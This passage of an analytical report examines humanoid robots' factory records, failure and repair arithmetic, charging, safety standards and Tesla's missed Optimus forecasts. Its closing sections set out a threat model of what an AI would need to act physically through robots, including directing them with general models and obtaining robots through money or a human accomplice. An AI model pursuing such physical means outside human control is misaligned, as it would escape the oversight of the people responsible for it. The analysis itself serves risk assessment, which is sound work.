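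The rate at which additional practice reduces failures matters more than the total. If every doubling of the data halved the failure rate, a robot that failed 10 percent of the time would need about 100 times as much data to fail 0.1 percent of the time. If every doubling cut the failure rate by only a fifth, it would need about 1.6 million times as much. Tesla could measure this with its first few hundred robots by testing them on objects and in rooms they had not practised with. A published curve of failure rate against amount of practice would be a much better guide to the Academy's prospects than the number of robots in it.

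Goldberg recommends that engineers instead use conventional programming to make robots useful enough to sell, then have the robots collect data as they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which does this with parcel-sorting machines, so he has a stake in the idea. The main advantage of this approach over the Academy is that customers pay for the robots while the data comes in, as they did with Tesla's cars.

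### What Optimus has done in Tesla's plants

The best-documented factory task is battery-cell sorting, which Tesla showed in May 2024. Optimus picked up cylindrical cells from a conveyor and inserted them into a tray. Kovac wrote at the time that one network, running on the robot's own computer, did this using data from its cameras and joint sensors. He said a couple of robots were being tested daily at real workstations in a Tesla factory. They were still somewhat slow and made mistakes, but could sometimes correct them.

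The robot was using a learned policy to do a rehearsed task under supervision, and the support rig visible in the video meant that falling was not a concern. Sorting cells is also easy to automate because the cells are identical and arrive in the same place, and factories already have fixed machines that handle such parts very quickly. The task was a reasonable first exercise for a humanoid, but it didn't show that a factory would have reason to use one.

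In January 2025 Musk predicted that Tesla would build several thousand Optimus robots that year and said he was confident they would be doing useful things by the end of it. On the call of 28 January 2026, he said Optimus was still in research and development. The robots had done some basic tasks in Tesla's factories, but they were there mainly to learn, and the company was not using them in any material way. Musk has an incentive to present Optimus favourably, so this admission is stronger evidence than Tesla's videos. It also means the battery-cell work had not become a regular job in the 20 months since the video.

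News about Optimus since then has mostly concerned manufacturing. PYMNTS wrote in July that the robot had already moved into production, but Musk said on the call it was covering that production would start soon. According to Teslarati, Tesla said in its October shareholder letter that the manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. That does not mean the robots can do much yet.

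*Маск пообещал робота, который будет убирать посуду и выносить мусор* also reports, again from unnamed sources, that Tesla uses the new robots on its production lines, but it does not describe a task. On the day of the shareholders' meeting in December, *Tesla Aktie* wrote that Musk still had to explain, among other things, how many robots work in Tesla's plants and what they achieve there. Tesla Mag found that the October letter did not give the number of robots built.

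Musk's comments on general ability are consistent with Optimus's thin factory record. In July, PYMNTS quoted him as saying that no humanoid robot can do generalised tasks and that Optimus "will be the first". He was describing a future ability, although the article's headline says that Optimus already learns by watching. Lambert also reported in September that the robots could not generalise.

Verified factory work by Optimus therefore consists of tests on simple tasks, with no published success rate or time between interventions. Tesla may have done more in private. But if it had a robot doing a full shift of useful work without help, it could easily show investors a video of the shift with a count of the parts moved, and it has not done so.

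### Musk's forecasts and what happened

Musk has been giving dates for Optimus since he announced it in August 2021. In *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that Musk had forecast low production for Tesla's own factories in 2025 and hoped for high production for other companies in 2026. According to the investor site longportapp.cn, the targets were 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, and Musk reportedly gave up the 2025 target mainly because of the robot's hand. On the call covered in Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he promised to unveil the third generation in early 2026. What seems to be a transcript of the spring 2026 call, on the financial site Equibles, gives 2026 as the start of production at Fremont.

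| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | a prototype in 2022 | met: Tesla showed two in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | production of a first version in 2023, he hoped | missed |
| April 2024 | useful tasks in Tesla's factory by the end of 2024 | missed, apart from tests |
| April 2024 | possibly sales to outsiders by the end of 2025 | missed |
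| July 2024 | high production for other companies in 2026, he hoped | missed: no outside deliveries |
| January 2025 | several thousand robots, doing useful things by the end of 2025 | missed |
| 2025 | 50,000 robots in 2026 | no count published, but far out of reach at the reported hundreds a week |
| October 2025 | third generation unveiled in February or March 2026 | missed: unfinished on 31 March |
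| January 2026 | very slow early production | correct so far |
| Spring 2026 | start of production at Fremont in 2026 | met: announced in October |
| October 2026 | video of tasks nobody preprogrammed, within a month or two | open until about 21 December |
| October 2026 | deliveries to outside firms around the end of 2027 | open |
| November 2026 | household chores within 12 to 18 months | open until about May 2028 |

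Musk has met some targets for showing a prototype or starting a production line, but he has missed every past deadline for getting the robots to do useful work or supplying them to outside customers. This is roughly what one would expect if Tesla is good at building machines and the hard part is getting the robots to do useful work.

Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Optimus with the Model 3 car. Musk wanted to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by December 2017, and Tesla reached that rate in the summer of 2018, about half a year late. Lateness alone is therefore no reason to think Optimus will fail. But Tesla already knew how to make a car that customers could use, and its main problem was making enough of them, while with Optimus it has to both develop a robot that customers can use and make enough of them.

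In April 2024, Tesla's forecast for the first Optimus deliveries to outside customers was the end of 2025, 20 months away. In October 2026, the forecast was the end of 2027, still 14 months away. The wait had shrunk by only six months in 30. If it kept shrinking at that rate, deliveries would start in the summer of 2032. That date is probably too pessimistic, because two forecasts are too few to establish a trend and Tesla now has a production line that it lacked in 2024. Still, the calculation is a good reason to treat the end of 2027 as an early date rather than a likely one.

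### Outside deliveries and the washing-up

At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk kept to roughly the same schedule. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he expects Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) adds that the AI5 chip meant for the robot should enter production in the second quarter.

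The first outside customers would be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock jobs. Homes would come later, according to the Swiss news report *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* from cash.ch. Musk has also suggested mining and ore processing, as *Роботов Tesla Optimus отправят добывать полезные ископаемые и перерабатывать руду* reports. Mining would be a much harder first job than moving parts in a tidy factory, because the ground is uneven, dust gets into joints, and a technician may be far away.

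Lambert reports that Tesla still has problems with the AI architecture, the hands and the robot's durability, and that Musk expects to solve them around the end of 2027. Deliveries are due at about the same time, so Tesla would have no time to prove the finished robots in its own plants first. Tesla could still deliver on time by sending a few robots to a friendly company, with Tesla engineers in attendance. That would be little evidence of autonomy unless the customer reported how often the engineers had to step in.

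According to Tesla Mag, Musk also told investors on the October call that he would be stunned if any rival had a remotely competitive robot by the time deliveries start. But Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company XPeng are at least as far along as Tesla. Going by the published schedules, Boston Dynamics is ahead of Tesla with outside customers, since GlobalFoundries is due to start testing Atlas in early 2027.

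In November 2026, Musk predicted that Optimus would wash and dry dishes, put them away and take out the rubbish within 12 to 18 months. He did not make clear whether he meant one robot in a Tesla kitchen or a product in customers' homes. A demonstration by May 2028, the end of that period, is quite possible, since a robot from Physical Intelligence washed a greasy frying pan in 2025.

The robot is much less likely to do it reliably in a stranger's house by then. The first deliveries are meant for industry, so Tesla would have at most a few months to go from supervised factory jobs to homes with wet glasses, unfamiliar cupboards and children underfoot. The robot would also have to pass something like the 3,000-item breakage test.

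## Working for months without human help

A robot that washed 3,000 items without breaking one could still need a person's help every day. To work alone for months, it also has to correct most of its own mistakes, keep itself charged, stay mechanically reliable and be safe for people who walk past.

### How small failure rates add up

If a job has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

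chance of completing the whole job = *p*^*n*

A robot that succeeds at 99 percent of its steps will complete a 100-step job only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it would complete the job about 90 percent of the time. Clearing up a kitchen can easily take 100 steps, since the robot has to pick up, scrape, rinse and rack every plate.

Factory tasks are mostly short and separate, so dropping one part does not affect later tasks. But a robot that does one task a minute for 20 hours a day attempts 1,200 tasks daily. The table shows what happens if every failure takes ten minutes of a person's time, for one robot and for the 25,000 that Hyundai plans to use.

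| Success rate per task | Interventions per robot per day | Chance of a day without one | Interventions per day, 25,000 robots | Eight-hour shifts needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12 | almost nil | 300,000 | 6,250 |
| 99.9% | 1.2 | 30% | 30,000 | 625 |
| 99.99% | 0.12 | 89% | 3,000 | 63 |
| 99.999% | 0.012 | 99% | 300 | 6 |

Playter's requirement for a useful factory robot was 99.9 percent. At that rate, Hyundai would need 625 shifts of human help a day for 62,500 shifts of robot work, or 1 percent. Even at 99 percent, each hour of help would support ten hours of robot work. A carmaker could therefore profit from robots that are far from autonomous. At 99.9 percent, about 17,500 of the 25,000 robots would still stop at least once on an average day and wait for help.

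To need a person only once a month on average, a robot at this pace could fail just once in 36,000 tasks, a success rate of 99.997 percent. A more realistic way to get there is for the robot to correct its own failures:

interventions per day = tasks per day × failure rate × share of failures the robot cannot correct

A robot that succeeds at 99 percent of its tasks and fixes nine out of ten of its failures needs a person 1.2 times a day, as often as one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and fixes none. To go a month between visits, the first robot would have to fix 359 out of 360 failures. Boston Dynamics taught Atlas to pick up dropped parts, which mattered because it let the robot fix one kind of failure itself.

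The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but often they aren't. A robot with a worn fingertip will drop one part after another, and an oily batch of parts will cause problems for every robot that handles it. Robots that share one neural network also share its faults, so a bad software update could stop the whole fleet overnight. A plant would then need far more people on some days than on others, and would have to keep enough available for the bad days.

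### Charging without a person

Atlas has a battery life of two to four hours, so it needs the equivalent of five to ten charges for 20 hours of work. Boston Dynamics says that Atlas walks to a charging station when its power runs low, swaps its own batteries and goes straight back to work. The empty batteries can charge while Atlas works, whereas Spot has to spend more than half its day on the dock. If each trip took five minutes, Atlas would lose between 25 and 50 minutes in 20 hours.

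Atlas has to keep its balance during a battery swap, so it can't remove its only source of power. It could replace one battery while another keeps it running, or rest its weight on the station. In its January 2026 announcement, Boston Dynamics does not explain how Atlas does this or give a success rate. The swap should be easier to automate than most factory tasks, because the battery and its slot always have the same shape and the station stays in one place. But a failed swap can leave the robot stranded. At a 99 percent success rate, a swap would fail about once every 10 to 20 days, and at 99.9 percent, about once every 100 to 200 days. Atlas therefore needs a success rate close to 99.9 percent before it can work alone for months.

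Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoid Digit moves crates in warehouses and factories, relies on fast charging instead. According to the company's *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, the newest model runs for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, which allows nearly 22 hours of work a day. Its predecessor, Digit 4, worked for two minutes per minute of charging, which allowed 16 hours a day.

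A fast charger has to supply about ten times the robot's average power consumption, and a robot that ran around the clock this way would put its battery through more than 5,000 full charges a year. Many lithium-ion batteries wear out after one or two thousand, so Agility would need an unusually durable type or a new battery several times a year. Swapping batteries is mechanically more complicated than plugging in, but it can wear the batteries out more slowly. If Atlas alternated between two sets, each would go through roughly 900 to 1,800 charges a year.

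### Wear and repair

On Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, Musk said that one of the remaining problems was making sure Optimus does not wear out after a month of use, according to Lambert. At 20 hours a day, a month is 600 hours. Musk did not say that today's robots last only that long, but his remark shows that he could not yet take a month of use for granted. ETV Bharat reports that he also admitted the design needs more work before Optimus can run for long periods without frequent repairs.

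In the transcript of the July call (Tesla, 2026), Musk describes a failed Optimus as a 70 kg robot that has "flopped over" and that people have to carry out "like a body". A humanoid has no wheels, so it can't be rolled away like a broken car. Agility treats 50 pounds (22.7 kg) as the limit for a one-person lift in regulated American workplaces. Optimus would weigh about three times that, and Atlas, at 90 kg, about four times. Clearing either robot from an aisle would take several people or a hoist.

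Humanoids are prone to breakdowns partly because they have so many joints. If one broken joint stops the robot, and joints fail at random at a constant rate, then

average time between breakdowns = average joint life ÷ number of joints

If each of Atlas's 56 joints lasted 10,000 hours on average, some joint would fail about every 179 hours, or every nine days at 20 hours a day. For the robot to average six months between joint failures, each joint would have to last about 204,000 hours on average. The real requirement may be lower, because an undamaged leg or arm can sometimes make up for a weak joint, and gears usually wear out gradually instead of failing at random. If a certain gear reliably lasted 5,000 hours, technicians could replace it after 4,000 to prevent a breakdown during work, but the robot would still depend on them.

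Tesla's engineers still worry about their custom gears. Gears wear in the legs and arms as well as in the hands, because the leg joints absorb an impact at every step and the arm joints carry every load. Touch sensors are another weak point, and Teslarati quotes Musk saying that it is hard to make soft ones that won't break "after a few thousand cycles". At one grip a minute, a robot reaches 3,000 cycles in just over two days.

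A large fleet can test software quickly, but it can't speed up a wear test in the same way. To show with 95 percent confidence that random breakdowns are at least 600 hours apart on average, Tesla would need about 1,800 hours of operation without a breakdown. A hundred robots could do that in 18 hours, but none of them would have run long enough to expose a gear that wears out after 500. Engineers can run single joints on a test bench under heavier loads than usual to wear them out faster, but the complete robot still needs months of use.

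Neither current humanoid has had much time to complete months of work without human help. If a production-quality Optimus had worked 20 hours a day since Tesla announced the first ones in October 2026, it would have worked only about 860 hours by the shareholders' meeting on 3 December. The product version of Atlas has had longer, but RMAC did not even start its pilot operations until June.

Neither robot has a published service life, whereas a fixed industrial arm commonly spends about a decade in a factory. Teslarati lists service life among the things Tesla is still refining. Jackowski, Boston Dynamics' general manager for Atlas, promised "the best reliability" in the industry with Hyundai's backing, but the announcement gives no figure in hours.

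The replaceable actuators in Atlas's hand make repairs easier, and the product version has far fewer unique parts than the research model. The January announcement does not cover who does repairs or how long they take. Since all of the 2026 robots go to RMAC and Google DeepMind, Boston Dynamics' own engineers probably do most of the repairs. An ordinary customer would need trained staff, spare parts or a service contract.

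If 25,000 robots each needed an hour's repair once a month, technicians would have to work about 104 eight-hour shifts a day. Handling everyday failures would take 625 shifts a day at a 99.9 percent success rate, but only 63 at 99.99 percent, which would make repairs the larger job. Better AI alone could reduce everyday failures, but people would still be needed for repairs.

### The longest humanoid deployments

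Two other American companies have had humanoids working for customers longer than Tesla or Boston Dynamics has. Their records suggest what is possible now, though most of the numbers come from the companies themselves.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The company's second-generation robot, Figure 02, took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three at a time on a fixture, where industrial robots welded them. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded over 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. That is about 125 shifts, which fits Figure's description of six months of daily use, with testing beforehand.

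The robot had to place each part within 5 mm in about two seconds and finish a full cycle in 84 seconds. Placing 90,000 parts at three per cycle would take 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours at the required speed. The robots therefore spent more than 500 of their 1,250 hours waiting, working more slowly or doing something else. For some of that time, the production line may not have needed parts.

Figure set targets of more than 99 percent correct cycles and no human interventions per shift. A shift at full speed has about 430 cycles, so a robot that was right 99 percent of the time would misload the fixture about four times. A robot could meet both targets only by correcting its mistakes itself or by doing much better than 99 percent. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met the targets. Figure mentions logging "every intervention", so it evidently has a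 count it could publish.

Figure describes hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no number. The forearm failed most often, because it packed three degrees of freedom into a tight space and was difficult to cool. The company removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of the next model, Figure 03. Finding faults like this is one of the main benefits of months of real work. Figure took the Figure 02 robots back and began retiring them after the deployment, so it isn't known how much longer they would have lasted.

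In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, BMW production manager Ulrich Wieland calls the pilot successful and says the plant is looking forward to using Figure 03 for parts sequencing, the same kind of work planned for Atlas. BMW's interest is better evidence of usefulness than Figure's own praise, but a carmaker may continue a promising experiment before it saves any money.

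Digit has been working for longer. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic crates called totes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) reports that GXO, the logistics company that runs the site, began a pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year contract in June 2024. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there, and Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, gives the same figure in *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*.

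At one tote a minute, moving 100,000 totes would take one robot 1,667 hours, or 83 days at 20 hours a day. That is a substantial record for a humanoid but little work for a warehouse over more than a year. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* cites Agility's figure of about 98 percent for Digit's accuracy at the site. If that means 2 percent of totes went wrong, there were around 2,000 failures, or 24 per 20-hour day at that pace, though some may have needed no human help. According to the same article, Agility's fleet software tracks the mean time between incidents, but the article does not give the result.

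Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across all its customers, including the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Amazon and Toyota's Canadian plants. Its announcement does not define an hour of operation, so the total may include time spent waiting. The market-research blog New Market Pitch, in *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), estimates that about 75 Digits are installed, within a range of 40 to 150. With 75 robots, the average would be under 900 hours each. The blog also says that Digit has worked daily eight-hour shifts at Schaeffler's plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025. Over 15 months of five-day weeks, that would be about 2,600 hours, twice Figure's total at BMW, but it is unclear from the blog's summary whether one robot worked all the shifts or several shared them.

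| Deployment | Duration | Hours | Work done | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | 11 months, with about six of daily use | over 1,250 | over 90,000 parts | forearm failed most often, no count |
| Digit at GXO | since June 2024, after a pilot | no figure | over 100,000 totes | about 2 percent, if accuracy means success |
| Digit at Schaeffler | since early 2025 | about 2,600 by mid-2026, estimated | no figure | no figure |
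| All Digit robots | about three years with customers | over 65,000 | no total | no figure |

Agility's revenue suggests that these deployments are still small. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026 in the company's stock-market filing. At $30 an hour, that would pay for about 5,800 hours of human work, or fewer than six full-time workers over those six months. The report also counted only three robots at Agility's flagship customer and only one deployment that a customer had confirmed. It quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that at most a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025 were working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

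Humanoids can therefore do simple, repetitive jobs at customers' sites for many months, as long as people are there to help and repair them. None of these records shows a humanoid working even one month without an intervention. Spot's record is still better documented, with an average of 140 hours between serious interventions at JET.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An ordinary industrial arm has a simple response to danger. It cuts the power, its brakes hold the joints, and the arm stays where it is, because its base is bolted to the floor. A standing humanoid needs power to balance, so the same response makes it fall. Locking the joints does not help either, since the robot then topples like a pole. The top of a uniform pole that falls from upright hits the floor at

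speed = √(3 × *g* × length)

If a rigid pole as tall as Atlas (1.9 m) toppled over, its top would hit the ground at about 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h. Atlas's knees would probably fold and slow the fall, but the 90 kg robot could still badly injure someone within two metres. Spot is easier to stop safely because it can fold its legs and lower its body half a metre to the ground.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, is based on the assumption that removing power makes a robot safe. Its first part requires an emergency stop that overrides every other command and cuts power, either immediately or after bringing the robot to a controlled halt. The stop must stay in force until a person resets it, so every emergency stop requires human intervention. The second part covers the whole installation. The usual ways to protect people are fences, sensors that stop the robot when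 someone approaches, and limits on the robot's speed and force.

According to BSI, the British standards body, humanoids need their own standard because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless factory trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so it still had to pass a wider vote by national standards bodies before publication. An American and Canadian technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, is also under development.

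Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will not cover some of the uses Musk has in mind for Optimus. The draft excludes homes, underground work and the handling of dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs.

Agility makes Digit sit down before the power goes off so that it doesn't fall. When Digit 5 detects a person, it can walk around them, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers the response if someone gets too close. Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos* (2026) adds that the robot can sit with its motors off, which makes it safer to approach, and has an emergency-stop button on its back.

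Sitting down takes time, so the robot has to detect people from some distance:

safe distance = walking speed × (detection time + sitting time) + reach of a fall

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot takes half a second to detect them and two seconds to sit, and it could fall on anyone within 1.9 m. The safe distance is about 5.9 m, or more if the robot is walking towards the person. If people in a busy warehouse came that close ten times an hour and each stop lasted a minute, the robot would lose a sixth of its working time. Keeping people out would avoid the delays, but the robot would again be working in an area of its own.

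So far, Digit has worked mainly in areas separated from workers. Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde conçu pour travailler* reports that earlier Digits were kept behind physical barriers and that Digit 5 is meant to work without them. According to Agility, Digit 4 was the first humanoid to pass an independent safety evaluation on a customer's production line under American workplace rules. That evaluation covered a robot with barriers around it, so it does not show that Digit 5 is safe without them.

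Boston Dynamics advertises "human detection and fenceless guarding" for Atlas. Fenceless guarding usually means that sensors monitor the area around a robot and slow or stop it when someone enters. In its January announcement, the company did not explain what Atlas does after detecting someone, or how it avoids falling if the power fails. At Hyundai's Georgia plant in 2025, the research model worked in a separate area, and at RMAC researchers stand nearby and watch.

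Tesla has not said how it keeps Optimus apart from workers in its factories. Engineers have stayed close to the robot during tests and public appearances, so their supervision is the only safeguard outsiders can confirm. Neither Tesla nor Boston Dynamics has reported a full shift in which ordinary employees worked beside its humanoid without an engineer watching.

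## What an AI would need to act in the world through these robots

As long as an engineer stands beside a humanoid, someone can stop it. The argument that these robots would give an AI physical means of its own concerns a time when nobody has to stand there. It has four premises:

1. A general AI model can direct the robots.
2. The robots can do a wide range of work.
3. Enough of them exist within the AI's reach.
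4. They can charge, repair and replace themselves without people.

The argument is about ability, so it doesn't depend on what the AI would want. All four premises have to hold at once. A million robots would be of little use to an AI if they needed a technician every week, or if their owner had locked the AI out.

### General models that already direct robots

Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 model had Spot tidy a living room by picking up shoes and soda cans, in a demonstration that grew out of a 2025 hackathon. According to Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, the engineers told the model that it had a mobile robot with cameras and an arm, and gave it a few tools for going to a place, taking a picture, identifying an object, grasping it and putting it down. Each tool is a small program that turns the model's request into commands for Spot's application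 programming interface (API), the set of functions that outside software can use.

The model does the job of a person steering Spot with the tablet. If the instruction is to put the shoes on the rack, the model requests a picture, finds a shoe in it and calls the tool for picking things up. Spot's own software works out the steps and arm movements. The tool then returns a message such as "I can't pick up something while my hand is full", and the model chooses the next action.

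The engineers had to spell out things a person would notice at once, for example that Spot's front cameras sit too low to show what is on a table. They give no success rate and call the work experimental.

Google has since improved the models. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports tests of how well they read gauges and other instruments. The version used in the living room got 23 percent right, while its successor got 86 percent, or 93 percent when it could zoom in and run small calculations. At 93 percent, a robot would still misread about 14 of every 200 gauges.

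A model that directs a robot also has to recognise when a task is finished or has failed, so that it can decide whether to try again. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the next version, ER 2, identified the moment to end an action 91.3 percent of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for noticing that a tray is full, but far too slow for catching a slipping glass. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes another demonstration with Spot, in which the model used the robot's navigation and arm functions to fetch objects for people.

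These models leave the movements to other software. In July 2026, DeepMind added a model that produces the movements itself and can control a whole humanoid "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). According to Innovation Post, engineers can adapt the model to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of training.

Parada (2026) announced an improved version on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says that Apollo 2 humanoids from the American company Apptronik used it to assemble car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories, succeeding 96 percent of the time. At that rate, a robot attempting one task a minute for 20 hours a day would fail 48 times a day. DeepMind also used Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest general model,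 to create thousands of training simulations, so general models now help train robots as well as direct them.

There is less evidence for Atlas. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas* reports that Boston Dynamics and DeepMind planned joint research at both companies with a new fleet of Atlas robots. DeepMind had already hired Boston Dynamics' former technology chief, Aaron Saunders, and UA.News lists Boston Dynamics among the partners that have the November model. But Google's success rates for whole humanoids come from Apptronik's robots, so nobody outside Boston Dynamics and DeepMind can tell how well a Gemini model controls Atlas.

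### Project Fetch

While Google built its models for robots, Anthropic tested whether its general model, Claude, could help people operate a robot they had never used. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams. Each team had a day to make a quadruped fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. The robot was Unitree's Go2, which costs $16,900, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*.

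Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes two teams, one using Claude, that worked with a robot in three stages. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and lidar, and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make it find and fetch a ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. Claude's team took about half as long on the tasks that both completed.

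Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Claude's team also made mistakes. They trained their program to recognise a green ball, and the robot then had trouble detecting it on green artificial grass.

Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the computer-based tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and let it move on to each new task. The times reported for Opus 4.7 are averages of three trials.

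| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks timed | not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Code written | 1,136 lines | 10,309 lines | 1,045 lines |

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but could not correct the push as the ball rolled off course. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that could fetch the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could too with more time and better supporting software.

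Three trials on one robot, run by the company that sells the model, are a small sample. The Go2's own software also kept it upright, so the tasks did not test the hardest part of robotics. Even so, the improvement is large, and Anthropic had not particularly tried to train the model for robotics. A general model can now use an unfamiliar machine without much difficulty if the machine has a usable interface. The premise that such a model can direct robots is therefore largely true for commands like "go there" and "pick that up", but still doubtful for anything that needs a quick, delicate correction.

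### How wide a range of work?

None of the three robots does a wide range of work yet. Spot inspects, Atlas is learning to sort and carry car parts, and Optimus has been tested on simple tasks. The Gemini Robotics 2 results reported by Innovation Post indicate how far a general model can extend the range of tasks that a humanoid with good hands can do. Those results all come from an Apptronik Apollo.

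| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pick an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick an object from a table | 68.4% |
| Pick an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Close a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

If the tasks were independent, a robot would unscrew an old bulb, screw in a new one and close the rubbish bag successfully on about 15 percent of attempts. A robot's range of skills matters more to an AI than to a carmaker, because something different breaks each time. A robot that can load one kind of tray perfectly would not help the AI replace a power supply.

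Google says that version 2.5 succeeds 30 to 100 percent more often than its predecessor in laboratory tests. A 100 percent improvement would raise the success rate with the light bulb from 36 to 72 percent. But Parada told Ars Technica that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on particular jobs and the ability to do many different jobs. The 96 percent success rate at Mercedes-Benz is for a few repeated jobs, so it would be a mistake to expect the same from a robot sent to fix whatever has gone wrong.

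### Robots built and robots planned

Headlines about millions of humanoids refer to the capacity of factories that are still starting up or under construction.

| | In use or being built now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Optimus | several hundred a week, according to unnamed sources | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027; eventually 1 million a year in California and 10 million in Texas |
| Atlas | about one a day | about one an hour in 2027; later a plant for up to 30,000 a year |
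| Spot | more than 1,500 with customers | no figure |

Tesla has not published a count of finished Optimus robots. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that the company's October update labels the Fremont operation "Early Ramp" and sets no production target. The figure of several hundred a week comes from another report, which Lambert relayed in September. *Маск пообещал робота, который будет убирать посуду и выносить мусор*, also citing unnamed sources, says that third-quarter output was in the hundreds a week, about ten times the second quarter's.

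If Tesla had made 200 to 500 robots a week since the beginning of July, it would have had 4,400 to 11,000 by the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, a large number for this industry. That total is hard to reconcile with Tesla's announcement in October that production had just started, unless the earlier robots came from a pilot line and did not meet production standards.

Musk aims to build 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat. To get there from 500 a week in late September 2026, Tesla would have to double its output about every 2.8 months for 15 months. Output rose faster than that between the second and third quarters, if the reports are right, but growth from almost nothing is easier. Musk told investors that it would take at least a year, perhaps a little longer, according to Tesla Mag.

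Suppliers may limit how many robots Tesla can build. Yicai's *特斯拉人形机器人产线双线推进* (2026) cites media reports that Tesla told its suppliers to be ready for 1,000 robots a week by September and 2,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year. Tesla's reported output was below the September target, whether or not suppliers met it.

The Texas plant is further behind. On 18 November the frame of its main building was about 65 percent complete, and Tesla hopes for mass production there in the summer of 2027.

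Boston Dynamics can build one Atlas a day and aims to build one about every hour in 2027, according to VnExpress. Hyundai wants to put 25,000 of them into its operations worldwide. Building that many would take 68 years at one a day, or almost three years at one an hour around the clock. The planned American plant could do it in ten months at full capacity, so the plan depends on a factory that Hyundai has yet to build. Falling costs will help. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Boston Dynamics has made some components 60 to 80 percent cheaper in moving from prototype to mass production.

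An AI could not count on getting access to all these robots. The Optimus robots stay inside Tesla, and this year's Atlas robots are all with Hyundai's training centre and DeepMind. An AI with money or a human accomplice would find it easier to buy a less capable robot from Unitree, which sells to anyone who can pay. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that Unitree's G1 humanoid starts at around $16,000 and that the company has shipped thousands of robots.

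### Who owns, updates and switches off the robots

Musk says Tesla will lease Optimus robots instead of selling them, according to *Себестоимость Tesla Optimus планируют снизить до $20 000* (2026), and La Opinión expects the first outside leases to go to companies with factories and warehouses like Tesla's own. A customer would then have a robot on its premises that belongs to Tesla and runs Tesla's software. Hyundai and its chairman own Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, and Hyundai's plants will be the largest user of that robot. Many of Spot's users are independent companies.

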